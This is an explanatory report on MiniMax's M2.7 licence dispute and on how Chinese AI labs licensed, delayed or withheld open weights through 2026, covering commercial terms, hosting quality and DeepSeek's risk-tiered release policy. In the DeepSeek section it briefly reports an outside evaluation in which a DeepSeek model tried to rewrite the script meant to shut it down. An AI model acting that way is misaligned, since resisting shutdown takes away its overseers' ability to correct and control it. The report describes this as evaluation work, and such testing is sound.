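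For M2.7, MiniMax replaced the drafts with a single non-commercial licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026). Much of the wording still comes from the MIT licence, but MiniMax changed "without restriction" to "for non-commercial purposes" and "sell copies" to "provide copies".

| | M2, original MIT licence | M2.5, model licence | M2.7, draft code licence | M2.7, final licence |
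|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | allowed | allowed | allowed | only with prior written permission |
| Credit to MiniMax | copyright notice in copies | copyright notice in copies | also the model's name on the interface of commercial products | also "Built with MiniMax M2.7" for commercial use |
| Prohibited uses | none | nine, including military | none | five, including military |
| Law and disputes | not mentioned | Singapore law and arbitration | not mentioned | not mentioned |

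The final licence defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". It gives three examples: selling products or services that use or rely on M2.7, using it commercially through an API, and deploying an altered version for a commercial purpose. Companies of any size need permission for commercial use and have to request it by email. The licence sets no fee, no deadline for an answer and no criteria for granting permission.

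Companies that get permission must also display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" on a website, in a blog post or in the product documentation. This is easier to meet than the draft's requirement to show the name on the interface.

MiniMax shortened M2.5's list of prohibited uses by dropping four items, including the bans on harassment and on fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. It kept the bans on military purposes, harming minors, harmful disinformation, discrimination and illegal content. The remaining bans apply to everyone, so a hobbyist who uses M2.7 for military purposes breaks the licence even without earning anything.

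### When MiniMax changed the terms

The news site Decrypt reported that MiniMax changed the terms after the weights had appeared. However, the user who linked to an earlier licence in the discussion on MiniMax's Hugging Face page said MiniMax made the change within the six hours before the release. Another user, in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, also reported that the repository's history showed a proper licence until moments before the release.

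News from the day of the release supports the users. The newsletter LLM Daily (2026) reported on 12 April that M2.7 came with a non-commercial licence, and quoted a Reddit user who found this "unfortunate". lmlearning.cn's update on MiniMax-M2.7 that day also reported the ban on commercial use. The ban was therefore in force on the first day, and very probably from the moment of release.

Decrypt may have meant the upload rather than the public release. The files had been in a private repository since about 9 April, so MiniMax did make the licence more restrictive after uploading the weights, but before the public could download them.

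MiniMax made two changes after the release, and Decrypt may have confused them with the ban. One was that Lee dropped the label "modified MIT license" after the complaints.

The other was a new fifth clause, "Permitted Free Uses", which lets people use and modify M2.7 free of charge for personal purposes or for non-commercial research or education. The clause is missing from the licence text that a user pasted at the start of the Hugging Face discussion. According to *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a post on the blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, MiniMax added it after users argued about whether writing code with a self-hosted copy was commercial. The blog is a weak source, but the discussion supports its account. When Lee replied on about 13 April, he was still asking users which clauses blocked legitimate uses. ScanCode LicenseDB had a copy with the new clause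 by 29 April, so MiniMax must have added it between those dates.

Some pages got the licence wrong. On 12 April, Sharma (2026), in *MiniMax M2.7 Is Open Source, and It's Rewriting Its Own Code*, gave it as Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. NVIDIA describes the model on its MiniMax M2.7 page as "ready for commercial/non-commercial use". It lists its own Open Model License as the one governing use, and mentions a modified MIT licence only as additional information. NVIDIA had prepared for the release beforehand, so it may have been describing the draft. A company that relied on either page could have built a product it had no right to sell.

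### Whether the label was wrong

The critics were right that M2.7 is not open source. One of them linked to the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria published by the Open Source Initiative. The sixth criterion forbids licences from excluding any field of activity, and gives business as an example. M2.7's licence excludes business use unless MiniMax agrees, and its ban on military use would violate the criterion even without that restriction.

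Another critic used the GNU project's older definition of free software, which requires the freedom to run, study, change and share a program for any purpose, and counted at least two violations. That is correct, because companies need permission to run M2.7 for their business or sell copies of it.

People who defended MiniMax in that thread on MiniMax's page mostly ignored the definitions. One described M2.7 as a "multi-million dollar model given to you for free research" and accused the critics of complaining about the packaging. The critics replied that they had nothing against proprietary models, only against advertising one as open source. Both sides can be right, since M2.7 is free and valuable to hobbyists and researchers but isn't open source.

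The label matters because developers use it to decide which models to try. AI Productivity argued that many choose open models to save money and to be sure of their legal position. A developer who sees "MIT" on a model card may reasonably stop reading there. Lee accepted this criticism and called the name "a poor choice of framing on our part".

Other companies had also applied the MIT name to more restrictive licences. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, collects several licences that fall short of the Open Source Definition. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, called Kimi K2's licence "modified MIT" because it required products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The French company Mistral used the same label for Devstral 2, although its licence gives no rights to companies earning more than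 $20 million a month. The label therefore meant little even before M2.7. MiniMax's licence was more restrictive than Mistral's because it excluded businesses of every size.

M2.5 was not open source by a strict standard either. The military ban in its model licence violates the sixth criterion, as M2.7's does. Willison considers even Kimi K2's licence non-compliant, and the display rule in MiniMax's modified MIT text is stricter than Kimi K2's because it applies to every commercial product. M2, under its original MIT licence, is therefore the only clear case of open source in the series, if one accepts that weights can be open source without the training data.

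For most businesses, the difference between M2 and M2.5 was minor. They could use M2.5 in a product straight away if they displayed its name. With M2.7, they have to wait for MiniMax's permission, which it may refuse.

### Lee's complaint about hosting providers

Lee said on X, in remarks a user quoted in the Hugging Face discussion, that MiniMax imposed the ban because hosting providers kept running its model badly under its name. He said some compressed it too much or sent it wrongly formatted text, while others had "silently swapped" it for something else. According to Lee, people who tried these services concluded that MiniMax made mediocre models, and careful providers "get drowned out in the noise".

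MiniMax's own measurements can be used to check this. Since M2, the company has published a test called the Provider Verifier, which sends the same requests to several hosts and compares their answers with those from MiniMax's own service. It mainly checks tool requests, the structured commands an agent uses to search the web or run a program. The table gives the February 2026 results for M2.5 and the worst result from January.

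| Service | Model | Requests answered | Agreement with MiniMax on when to use a tool | Correct tool requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | M2.5 | 100% | – | 97.3% |
| SiliconFlow | M2.5 | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Atlas Cloud | M2.5 | 100% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Novita | M2.5 | 100% | 99.1% | 97.5% |
| Fireworks | M2.5 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| GMI Cloud | M2.1 | 83.7% | 81.4% | 84.6% |

GMI Cloud's copy of M2.1 was plainly faulty. It failed to answer about one in six requests, even though the test allows ten attempts at each. Anyone who used the model there would have got a bad impression of it. But of the 14 results MiniMax published for outside hosts from December to February, only three showed a host answering fewer than 99% of requests.

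Lee's complaint had more support in December. M2 followed instructions about less common languages in 90% of cases on MiniMax's service, but in only 20 to 50% at the five outside hosts. Carelessness by the hosts can't explain the whole gap, because M2 scored only 50% even when MiniMax ran it with vLLM. In February, M2.5 scored 70 or 80% at the four outside hosts and 90% on MiniMax's service, so the gap had narrowed considerably before M2.7 came out.

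These tests could miss some of what Lee described. Strong compression may barely affect a simple tool request but still ruin a long programming task. MiniMax also tested fairly well-known hosts, and the worst copies may have been on services it didn't test.

Moonshot had the same trouble with its own models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports a stark difference between the official service and an outside one on a public benchmark. Further tests showed that such differences were widespread and that many came from wrong settings. Lee was therefore describing a real problem, though MiniMax's figures suggest that most of the hosts it tested were performing reasonably well by early 2026.

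### Permission, trademarks, the AGPL or public tests

The permission rule addresses the problem because MiniMax can refuse a host that runs the model badly, or make good quality a condition of the agreement. But the rule also covers companies that cannot cause the problem. If a firm runs M2.7 for its own programmers, no outside customer will judge MiniMax by that copy. A rule for companies that sell access to the model would have been enough, and Moonshot later included one for large hosts in the Kimi K3 licence.

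The wider ban makes more sense if MiniMax also wanted to protect its income. Lee was fairly open about this, describing the licence as a balance between open-source values and "business sustainability". Old Zhang's AI Learning blames cheap subscriptions to open models from Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud.

Critics in the discussion proposed using trademark law instead. Anyone would be able to host and sell M2.7, but only hosts that met MiniMax's standards could use the MiniMax name. One user suggested standards such as at least 8 bits per weight, the full context length and a minimum speed. The proposal fits Lee's complaint, because his main worry was MiniMax's reputation.

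MiniMax would have to give up the display duty for this to work, since it can hardly require hosts to show its name and also forbid them to use it. Trademark law would give MiniMax a strong case against a host that sold a different model as M2.7, but a weaker one against a host that sold a bad copy of the real model, because sellers can usually name a product truthfully. MiniMax might have to sue in several countries, and trademark law wouldn't help it against a competent host that charged less.

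Another proposal was the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), which meets the Open Source Definition. Under the AGPL, anyone who modifies a program and offers it over a network must give users the modified source code. The user who proposed it thought it would address MiniMax's commercial worries, but it probably wouldn't, because a host could run the unmodified weights and charge less than MiniMax without having to disclose anything.

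The AGPL would not do much for quality either. A host that compressed M2.7 would presumably have to publish the compressed files. An expert could then see what had gone wrong, but most customers would never look. The AGPL could bring in some money if MiniMax also sold a separate licence to companies that wanted to avoid the AGPL's conditions. Another suggestion in the thread is close to this.

Public testing addresses the quality problem directly and doesn't need a special licence. Moonshot's test suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix mistakes before customers use them, and it plans to keep a public ranking. MiniMax had its own test before M2.7. While the test was in use, the host Atlas Cloud went from answering 90.7% of requests for M2 in December to answering all requests for M2.5 in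 February. Since then, MiniMax has published results only for its own service, so nobody can tell whether the new licence improved quality at outside hosts.

Public tests combined with a trademark policy would have addressed Lee's stated problem better than the permission rule does, and would have left ordinary businesses free to use the model. But unlike the permission rule, they could not have brought MiniMax any income from competing hosts.

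### What four kinds of user may do

The licence lets a hobbyist run M2.7 on a Mac to write programs for fun. Its fifth clause allows "self-hosted deployment for coding" as a personal use, and the display duty applies only to commercial use. Lee described personal use as having "no strings attached", which isn't quite true because the licence prohibits five uses. One critic overstated the limits by arguing that the permission ends as soon as someone might earn a cent. The commercial terms cover uses *primarily* intended for profit, so a small donation for a free program should not matter. Selling an app that sends questions to M2.7 is clearly commercial.

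A university laboratory can also use M2.7 freely for research and teaching, and can fine-tune the model and share the result for non-commercial purposes. It is less clear whether the licence allows research that a company pays for and expects to profit from, because it doesn't specify whose intention counts. Research for a defence ministry could break the ban on military purposes even if the university earns nothing and publishes everything.

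The hardest case is a firm that runs M2.7 on its own server to help its programmers write code faster. The firm seems to need permission because it is seeking a commercial advantage, even though it doesn't sell access to the model. According to Old Zhang's AI Learning, Lee said that self-hosted use for coding was "absolutely allowed and free". The fifth clause also mentions self-hosted coding, but only as an example of personal use, and a company's work is not personal in the ordinary sense.

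Lee was more careful about companies, writing on Hugging Face that enterprise use was "not necessarily paid" but that companies should get in touch. The licence requires written permission, and a general forum remark is a poor substitute, so the firm should ask MiniMax and keep the reply. In another thread on MiniMax's page, a user warned that employees who used M2.7 at work without their company's approval could get into serious trouble. The user compared it to selling stolen goods, which is exaggerated, but a company's lawyers would probably object. A freelance programmer working for clients at home falls between the hobbyist and the firm, and the licence is unclear about that case.

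A paid hosting service clearly needs MiniMax's permission and must display the model's name. Old Zhang's AI Learning reports that Ollama got a commercial licence before it offered M2.7 as a cloud service. Together AI and Fireworks charge the same prices for M2.7 as MiniMax does. This could mean that MiniMax gives permission only to hosts that don't undercut it, but the hosts may simply copy its prices.

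In practice, the host's agreement with MiniMax should also cover the host's customers, even though the definition of commercial use includes using M2.7 through an API for business. One Hugging Face user gave the example of Cursor, the maker of a programming tool, which by that user's account used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks under an agreement between Fireworks and Moonshot. A business can thus use M2.7 without negotiating with MiniMax by buying access from an approved host, though it loses the advantages of having the files on its own machines.

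How well MiniMax could enforce these terms is uncertain. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which a computer calculates during training. If it doesn't, MiniMax would have to show that the user had accepted the licence as a contract. M2.5's model licence covered acceptance, termination and arbitration in Singapore, but M2.7's covers none of these. A large company would still be unwise to ignore the licence, since even a weak lawsuit costs money.

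### Whether the licence covers code written by M2.7

Some critics believed that the licence also restricts M2.7's output. One gave the example of someone who uses the model at the weekend to fix a graphics driver in Linux, the free operating system. If Google and Amazon then ran the corrected version on their servers, Linux would, on this view, contain "illegal code", because the companies would be using M2.7's output commercially without permission.

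The licence gives this argument little support. It restricts "the Software" and derivative works of it, and never mentions the model's output. In copyright law, a derivative work normally has to take something from the original, as a translation or film version of a novel does. A driver fix contains none of M2.7's weights, so it is probably not a derivative work. Google would be using the fix, not the model. Since the fifth clause now allows personal coding, the volunteer would not be breaking the licence either.

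Another user argued that the military ban would make M2.7 useless for most free software projects. Many of these use the GNU General Public License, which forbids adding such restrictions. The ban would conflict with that license only if it covered the code M2.7 writes, rather than just the running of the model.

The critics' argument is stronger for code written for a business, because asking M2.7 to write a commercial program is itself a use of the model for commercial advantage. A firm that does this without permission may break the licence, even if MiniMax has no claim on the finished code. The firm could then face a lawsuit, though its customers should be safe.

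It is unclear whether the licence's definition of commercial use covers selling a program that M2.7 wrote. The definition includes selling products that "rely on" M2.7, which most naturally means products that need the model to work. The licence also does not address training another model on M2.7's answers. The new model might imitate M2.7 closely, but it would contain none of the original weights.

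MiniMax could have settled most of these worries with a sentence giving up any rights in the output. It had already addressed output in M2.5's model licence, which excludes any warranty for the model's "output and results". When it added the fifth clause in April, MiniMax told hobbyists that they could write code with M2.7 but did not say how they could use that code.

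## What MiniMax and other Chinese laboratories released afterwards

Despite Ryan Lee's fears, the backlash against the M2.7 licence did not prevent another open release. MiniMax announced its next large language model, M3, seven weeks after it published the M2.7 weights. This time the company promised at launch to publish the weights, did so in under two weeks and relaxed the licence. It published two more models by October and promised another in December. Its Chinese rivals were just as active, so there is now fairly good evidence for testing the prediction that Chinese laboratories would stop publishing weights.

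### MiniMax's next four models

MiniMax announced M3 on 1 June. It accepts up to a million tokens at once, about five times as many as M2.7, and handles images and video as well as text. VentureBeat reported at launch that the company's leaders planned to publish the weights within ten days under an open-source licence. The weights came out on 12 June, according to TMTPost's *免费的代价* (2026), an article about how Chinese AI companies earn money abroad. The release was about a day late and the licence wasn't strictly open source, but this made little difference to anyone who had planned around the promise.

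| Model | Announced | Weights available | Wait | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.7 | 18 March | 12 April | 25 days | all businesses need permission |
| M3 | 1 June | 12 June | 11 days | permission needed above $20 million in yearly revenue |
| H3 | 31 July | apparently at launch | none | same threshold, but excludes the EU, UK, South Korea and US |
| M3.1 Flash | 19 October | 23 October | 4 days | apparently the same as M3 |
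| M4 | 3 December | not yet on 4 December | – | not yet published |

H3 generates video clips of up to 15 seconds with sound. TMTPost's *MiniMax，拼命游过斩杀线* (2026) calls it the company's first open video model. MiniMax had kept this part of its business closed even when developers thought of it as an open company. TMTPost suggests that MiniMax had little choice, because ByteDance's Seedance dominated AI video and free weights were a way to attract developers and chip makers who would improve H3 at their own expense.

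Many of those developers could not legally use it. Shinku's *People in the United States of America can't use this model* quotes the licence's list of "Excluded Territories": the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. MiniMax's *Any License Question Ask here!* attributes the American exclusion to the company's court case with the Hollywood studios and the other exclusions to unsettled rules for AI video. MiniMax sells its API worldwide and can filter what people make through it, but it has no control over a downloaded copy. The company described the exclusion as "not yet" rather than "not ever", and people in those places can apply for a licence.

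Lee told one user that applicants would get access automatically. If so, the exclusion is more of a formality than it looks, though the form asked for a company name, which hobbyists don't have. Another user complained that MiniMax had promoted H3 heavily as an open-weight model without first making clear that much of its audience could not legally use it. The legal explanation is believable, since the studios had sued. The exclusion also protects API sales in the United States, where MiniMax earned roughly a fifth of its revenue.

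For businesses elsewhere, H3's terms resemble M3's. The hosting provider Atlas Cloud reports that commercial products must display the model's name and that users with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need written permission.

M3.1 Flash, a faster and cheaper version of M3, had the shortest gap of the language models between the launch of the service and the release of the weights. TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) dates the launch to 19 October and the weights to 23 October. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash-GGUF*, a set of compressed copies, has the licence tag "minimax-community", which matches the name of M3's licence.

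MiniMax processed more than 100 trillion tokens with M3.1 Flash in the model's first 72 hours, 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax开源M3.1 Flash* (2026) reported. A developer can evidently attract heavy use in even a few days without competition. Ten chip makers and several hosting providers, including Together AI and Fireworks, then supported the model on the day its weights came out. MiniMax must have been working with the hosts before that day, even though Lee had complained about them in April.

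### The $20 million threshold

MiniMax's community licence for M3 keeps the M2.7 licence's broad definition of commercial use and its five prohibited uses, including military ones. It changes how much a business has to do before it can use the model commercially.

Any business that uses M3 in its products or services must display the words "Built with MiniMax M3", a requirement carried over from M2.7. If those products earn no more than $20 million a year, the business must also email MiniMax once to say that it uses the model. It needs written permission in advance only if they earn more than that, whereas M2.7 requires businesses of any size to get permission.

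A start-up can therefore build on M3 without waiting for permission. But if its product grows from $15 million to $25 million a year, it will need permission just when replacing M3 would be most disruptive. The licence sets no fee and no criteria for granting permission, so MiniMax would have a strong bargaining position. A careful company would ask for written terms well before it reached the threshold.

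On MiniMax's Hugging Face page for M3, several users thanked the company for listening to the complaints about M2.7, and one credited Lee with persuading the legal team. The backlash seems to have helped Lee's side, contrary to what he had feared.

One user still objected to the definition of commercial use, writing that on a strict reading almost everything needs permission. Others believed that the terms covered only companies selling access to the model, and that anyone could use it to write commercial software. Small businesses don't need permission in any case, and only have to send a notice and display the name. For larger businesses, the licence doesn't make clear whether a product that earns $50 million a year counts towards the threshold if the company's programmers used M3 to write it.

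On MiniMax's page for M2.7, a user who wanted to use the model professionally asked Lee to "backport" the M3 licence, meaning to apply its terms to the older model. The user probably wanted M2.7 for its smaller size, even though M3 is better and has easier terms. M3's 428 billion parameters take up about 214 gigabytes at 4 bits each, while M2.7 needs about 114 and fits on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory. A freelancer with such a computer can run M2.7 but not M3, and needs permission to use M2.7 for paid work. MiniMax would give up little by agreeing, since few companies would pay for an M2.7 licence when most can use M3 for free.

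Moonshot also set a $20 million threshold for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it released on 17 July, but it counts different revenue. According to TMTPost's comparison, a company must sign a contract with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million over twelve months from selling access to models. Companies that use K3 internally or build it into their own products don't need a contract, but they must display the name "Kimi K3" if they have over 100 million monthly users or earn more than $20 million a month.

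M3's threshold depends instead on the revenue of the particular product or service. The table shows the difference this makes. M2.7 and M3 also require the business to display the model's name in all three cases.

| Business | M2.7 | M3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up whose app uses the model and earns $3 million a year | permission | notice | nothing |
| Software company whose product uses the model and earns $50 million a year | permission | permission | nothing |
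| Large cloud company whose new service for the model earns $5 million a year | permission | notice | contract |

Moonshot's rule targets hosts, the companies that can take its API customers. MiniMax's rule applies to any successful product, even one that doesn't compete with MiniMax, yet it lets a very large cloud company start hosting M3 with just an email. Moonshot's rule is better designed to protect API income. MiniMax's makes more sense if the company also hopes to sell licences to successful software companies.

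### Safety evaluations before the weights of M4

M4 is MiniMax's largest model by far. MiniMax says it has 2.74 trillion parameters, about twelve times M2.7's total, with 66 billion active for each token. The company launched it on 3 December as a paid service, at $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens. According to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026), MiniMax will publish the weights only after its own staff and outside evaluators have checked the model's safety, and hopes the checks will take no more than a few weeks.

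M4's weights were still unavailable on 4 December, when PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, reported that MiniMax's repository for the model contained only a technical report and a notice that weights would follow, with no licence and no date. As with M2.7 in March, users had a paid service but no weights to download. This time, however, MiniMax itself had publicly promised to release them, which it had not done when M2.7 launched.

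MiniMax had also been planning for some time to publish M4. *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July report by The Information that the company was building a 2.7-trillion-parameter model and aimed to open-source it, possibly in the third quarter. The size matches that of M4, which came out at least two months after the report. The report relied on two unnamed people, but it makes it less likely that MiniMax invented its December promise to please developers.

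Safety evaluations are a new reason for a delay at MiniMax, which gave no official explanation for the wait for M2.7. They are also convenient, because the company can sell M4 without competition while they last. But there is some evidence that the concern is more than an excuse. TrustList, a software directory, notes that MiniMax has reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities and will give a separate Cyber edition only to approved research institutions. MiniMax loses some sales this way, which it probably would have avoided if it only wanted an excuse.

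DeepSeek published a much more detailed set of conditions on the same day. Its 12-page policy summary covers the dangers of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek gives each new model a level for each danger by comparing it with other companies' models. The table combines the accounts in 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, and 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

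| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the best open-weight model | ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading models | further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | equal to or above the leading models | committee approval and a documented safety margin |

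The further analysis covers how close the model comes to certain "red lines", given where people will run it, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't release the weights.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model approved for the online service needs a separate approval before DeepSeek publishes its weights. An outside evaluation from the previous week shows why. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It tried in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% without them. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters, so DeepSeek turns the filters off when it tests any model it may publish.

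Whether a DeepSeek model falls into L1 depends on the best model that anyone can download, so a rival can lower DeepSeek's requirements by publishing a stronger one. If Moonshot releases a model that is very good at hacking, a DeepSeek model that is slightly worse at it falls into L1 and needs only the ordinary evaluation. This is partly reasonable, because criminals could already use the stronger model. But if every laboratory followed this rule, each could publish a model slightly below the current best without much scrutiny, and only a company that surpassed the current best would have to examine the risks closely.

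It is unclear how firmly the policy binds DeepSeek. The committee has at least seven members from the company's own teams, including its product and management teams, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. 刘 doubts that voluntary commitments will hold when they conflict with commercial interests. The document had also disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), though users had saved copies. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or may only be correcting it.

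Even so, the document is the clearest statement by a Chinese laboratory of when it would keep weights private. It also repeats DeepSeek's commitment to open weights, which ciw.news had in April called exceptional. For the first time, a Chinese company known for openness had a written procedure that might keep its best model closed, and the stated reason was safety rather than money.

### Why some laboratories charge hosts and others don't

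Hardly anyone can run K3 or M4 at home. At 4 bits per weight, M4 would take up about 1,370 gigabytes and need ten H200 processors, whereas M2.7 fits on one. Most people will use such models through a hosting provider even if the weights are free, so the terms for hosts matter more than they did with M2.7.

According to TMTPost's comparison, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August and asking for up to 30% of their revenue from hosting K3. The figure comes from three unnamed people, and the talks were at an early stage. K3's licence only requires large hosts to sign a contract and sets no percentage.

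A 30% share would give a developer income from customers it loses to hosts and limit how far those hosts can undercut it. In the earlier example, the software firm's monthly tokens cost $133 to process, and the developer charges $222. A host that gets the weights for free can make a profit at any price above $133. If it owes the developer 30% of its revenue, it has to charge $190 to cover its costs, because 70% of $190 is $133. The developer then receives $57 a month from a customer it has lost, and the host can undercut it by at most $32 instead of $89. K3's real costs are different, but any developer with this kind of contract gains in both ways.

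Collecting the money is harder. Large cloud companies sell models in contracts that also cover storage, computing and discounts, so somebody has to decide how much of the price belongs to K3. Moonshot would also want to check how many tokens the hosts had sold, but the hosts have to protect their customers' data. TMTPost names these two problems as the sticking points in the talks.

Zhipu, by contrast, released GLM-5.3-Flash under the unmodified MIT licence, which lets any company host, alter and sell the model without asking or paying Zhipu. The model first appeared anonymously on 20 August, under the name Ox Alpha, on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, a program for coding agents. Anyone could use it for free, and more than 500,000 people did so during the test, at Zhipu's expense. Six days after the model appeared, Zhipu said it was its own and published the weights.

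TMTPost attributes the difference to how the companies earn their money. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu earned 825 million yuan from its API and developer platform, 86.5% of its revenue. Developers who get used to a GLM model anywhere may later become paying customers on Zhipu's own platform. On this view, free weights are cheap advertising for Zhipu, while a company that reaches customers mainly through other hosts has to charge those hosts.

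The explanation is incomplete, because by TMTPost's own figures Moonshot also gets more than 70% of its income from its API, yet it didn't use the MIT licence. The differences between the models probably matter too. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 as the best open-weight model when it came out, and a host could make good money from it. Zhipu sells GLM-5.3-Flash in China for a tenth of the price of GLM-5.3, so it has less income to lose if other companies host the model, and they would also earn less from it. Moonshot was also preparing to list in Hong Kong, and contracts with three of the world's largest cloud companies would impress investors.

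DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, but its very low prices make hosting its models unattractive to other companies. In July it cut the price of repeated input for V4-Flash to 0.02 yuan per million tokens, less than a third of a US cent. MiniMax charged about twenty times as much for M2.7. Output from V4-Flash costs about $0.28 per million tokens. A host can't take many customers from DeepSeek at those prices without losing money, so DeepSeek has little reason to restrict hosts in its licence.

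Alibaba came closest to what ciw.news had predicted. In mid-November it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). On 4 December TechNode reported that Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer. The small model can bring developers to Alibaba's cloud, and customers who want Qwen4-Max have a reason to choose that cloud because others can't offer the model. The policy wasn't new, though, since Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025.

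| Company | Model | Weights | Terms for hosts | How it earns money from models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3-Flash | August | none (MIT) | mostly its own API |
| DeepSeek | V4 series | published | mostly none (MIT) | API at very low prices |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July | contract for large hosts | mostly its own API, and a share from hosts |
| MiniMax | M3 | June | permission above $20 million | consumer apps, API, custom models |
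| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | closed | – | its cloud business |

MiniMax fits none of these patterns neatly. In 2025 it still relied mainly on consumer apps, and its API business, which free weights could bring customers to, was smaller than Zhipu's. But it has found another way to earn money from an open model. On 3 September the Saudi company HUMAIN released humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned from MiniMax. MiniMax made it by training M3 further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. HUMAIN reports that the model averaged 89.37% on seven public tests of Arabic and ranked first on five.

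Anyone could have downloaded M3 and attempted the same thing, but HUMAIN paid MiniMax, which knew the model best. Alibaba similarly kept buying MiniMax's API when it could have hosted the models itself. A single customer backed by a sovereign wealth fund is weak evidence about the wider market, but this kind of income doesn't shrink when the weights are free, and it may well depend on customers being able to keep the finished model.

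### Three months behind the best closed models

By December 2026, open-weight models were quite close to closed ones. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored roughly the same on Artificial Analysis's tests as the best publicly available closed models had about three months earlier. The gap should have kept growing if the best Chinese models had stayed private.

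The gap depends on the kind of work. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Three months is an average over many tests, so a company may find a much larger or smaller difference for a particular job.

M4 may narrow the gap once MiniMax releases its weights. In MiniMax's technical report, it beats every open-weight model on 27 of 30 tests, and K3.1 Pro wins the other three. PyTorchKR points out that some comparisons are uneven. For example, MiniMax's own M3.1 Flash graded two of the finance tests, and on one coding test M4's score is automatic while the other models' scores come from human votes.

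M4 is still clearly behind the best closed models on long programming jobs. It scored 33.0 on FrontierCode-AA 2.0, compared with 48.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 44.0 on SWE-Marathon, compared with 73.3. 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), an enthusiastic review by a Chinese technology site with early access, found M4 as good as the leading American models at building web interfaces but somewhat weaker than Google's Gemini 4 models in general.

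While DeepSeek's models are a few months behind, they will rarely reach L3, where its strictest rule applies, so most of its releases should need committee approval at most. If open models caught up completely, each new flagship would reach L3 in some area, and DeepSeek would have to show a safety margin before publishing its weights.

### Withheld, delayed or restricted

MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all kept publishing weights through at least the end of 2026, contrary to the prediction that Chinese laboratories would stop. MiniMax also opened a type of model that it had always kept closed. Alibaba withheld its flagship, Qwen4-Max, but it had withheld flagships before, so this is weak evidence of a change. The main open question is whether MiniMax will publish M4. If it never does, ciw.news will have been right about the company's best model, though months early and possibly for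 the wrong reason.

A weaker version of the prediction, that laboratories would sell new models for a while before publishing their weights, describes 2026 well. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), and Raschka dates the weights to 4 November, twelve days later. The gap was eleven days for M3 and four for M3.1 Flash. It was six days for GLM-5.3-Flash, though Zhipu can't have delayed those weights for the income, because people used the model for free.

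These waits were all less than half as long as the one for M2.7. Few companies choose, test and install a new model within two weeks, so most would hardly notice waits this short. A delay for safety evaluations is harder to plan around, since nobody knows how long the evaluations will take or whether the model will pass. MiniMax estimates a few weeks for M4, which is encouraging, but M2.7 came later than the company's head of engineering had estimated.

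The best-supported version is that companies would publish weights on terms that bring in money. Moonshot and MiniMax both did this with their best models and set the limit at $20 million. ciw.news didn't predict such licences, but it correctly identified the laboratories' motive, which was to be paid when other companies profited from their work. The laboratories found that they could ask for payment without withholding the weights.

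Some of the later terms were looser, however. M2.7's ban on unlicensed commercial use was the strictest term MiniMax set for a language model in the M series, and the company relaxed it after two months. A small firm could build a product on M3 after sending one email, and a firm of any size could use K3 in its own products. Companies that wanted no conditions could use GLM-5.3-Flash, which Zhipu said scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.
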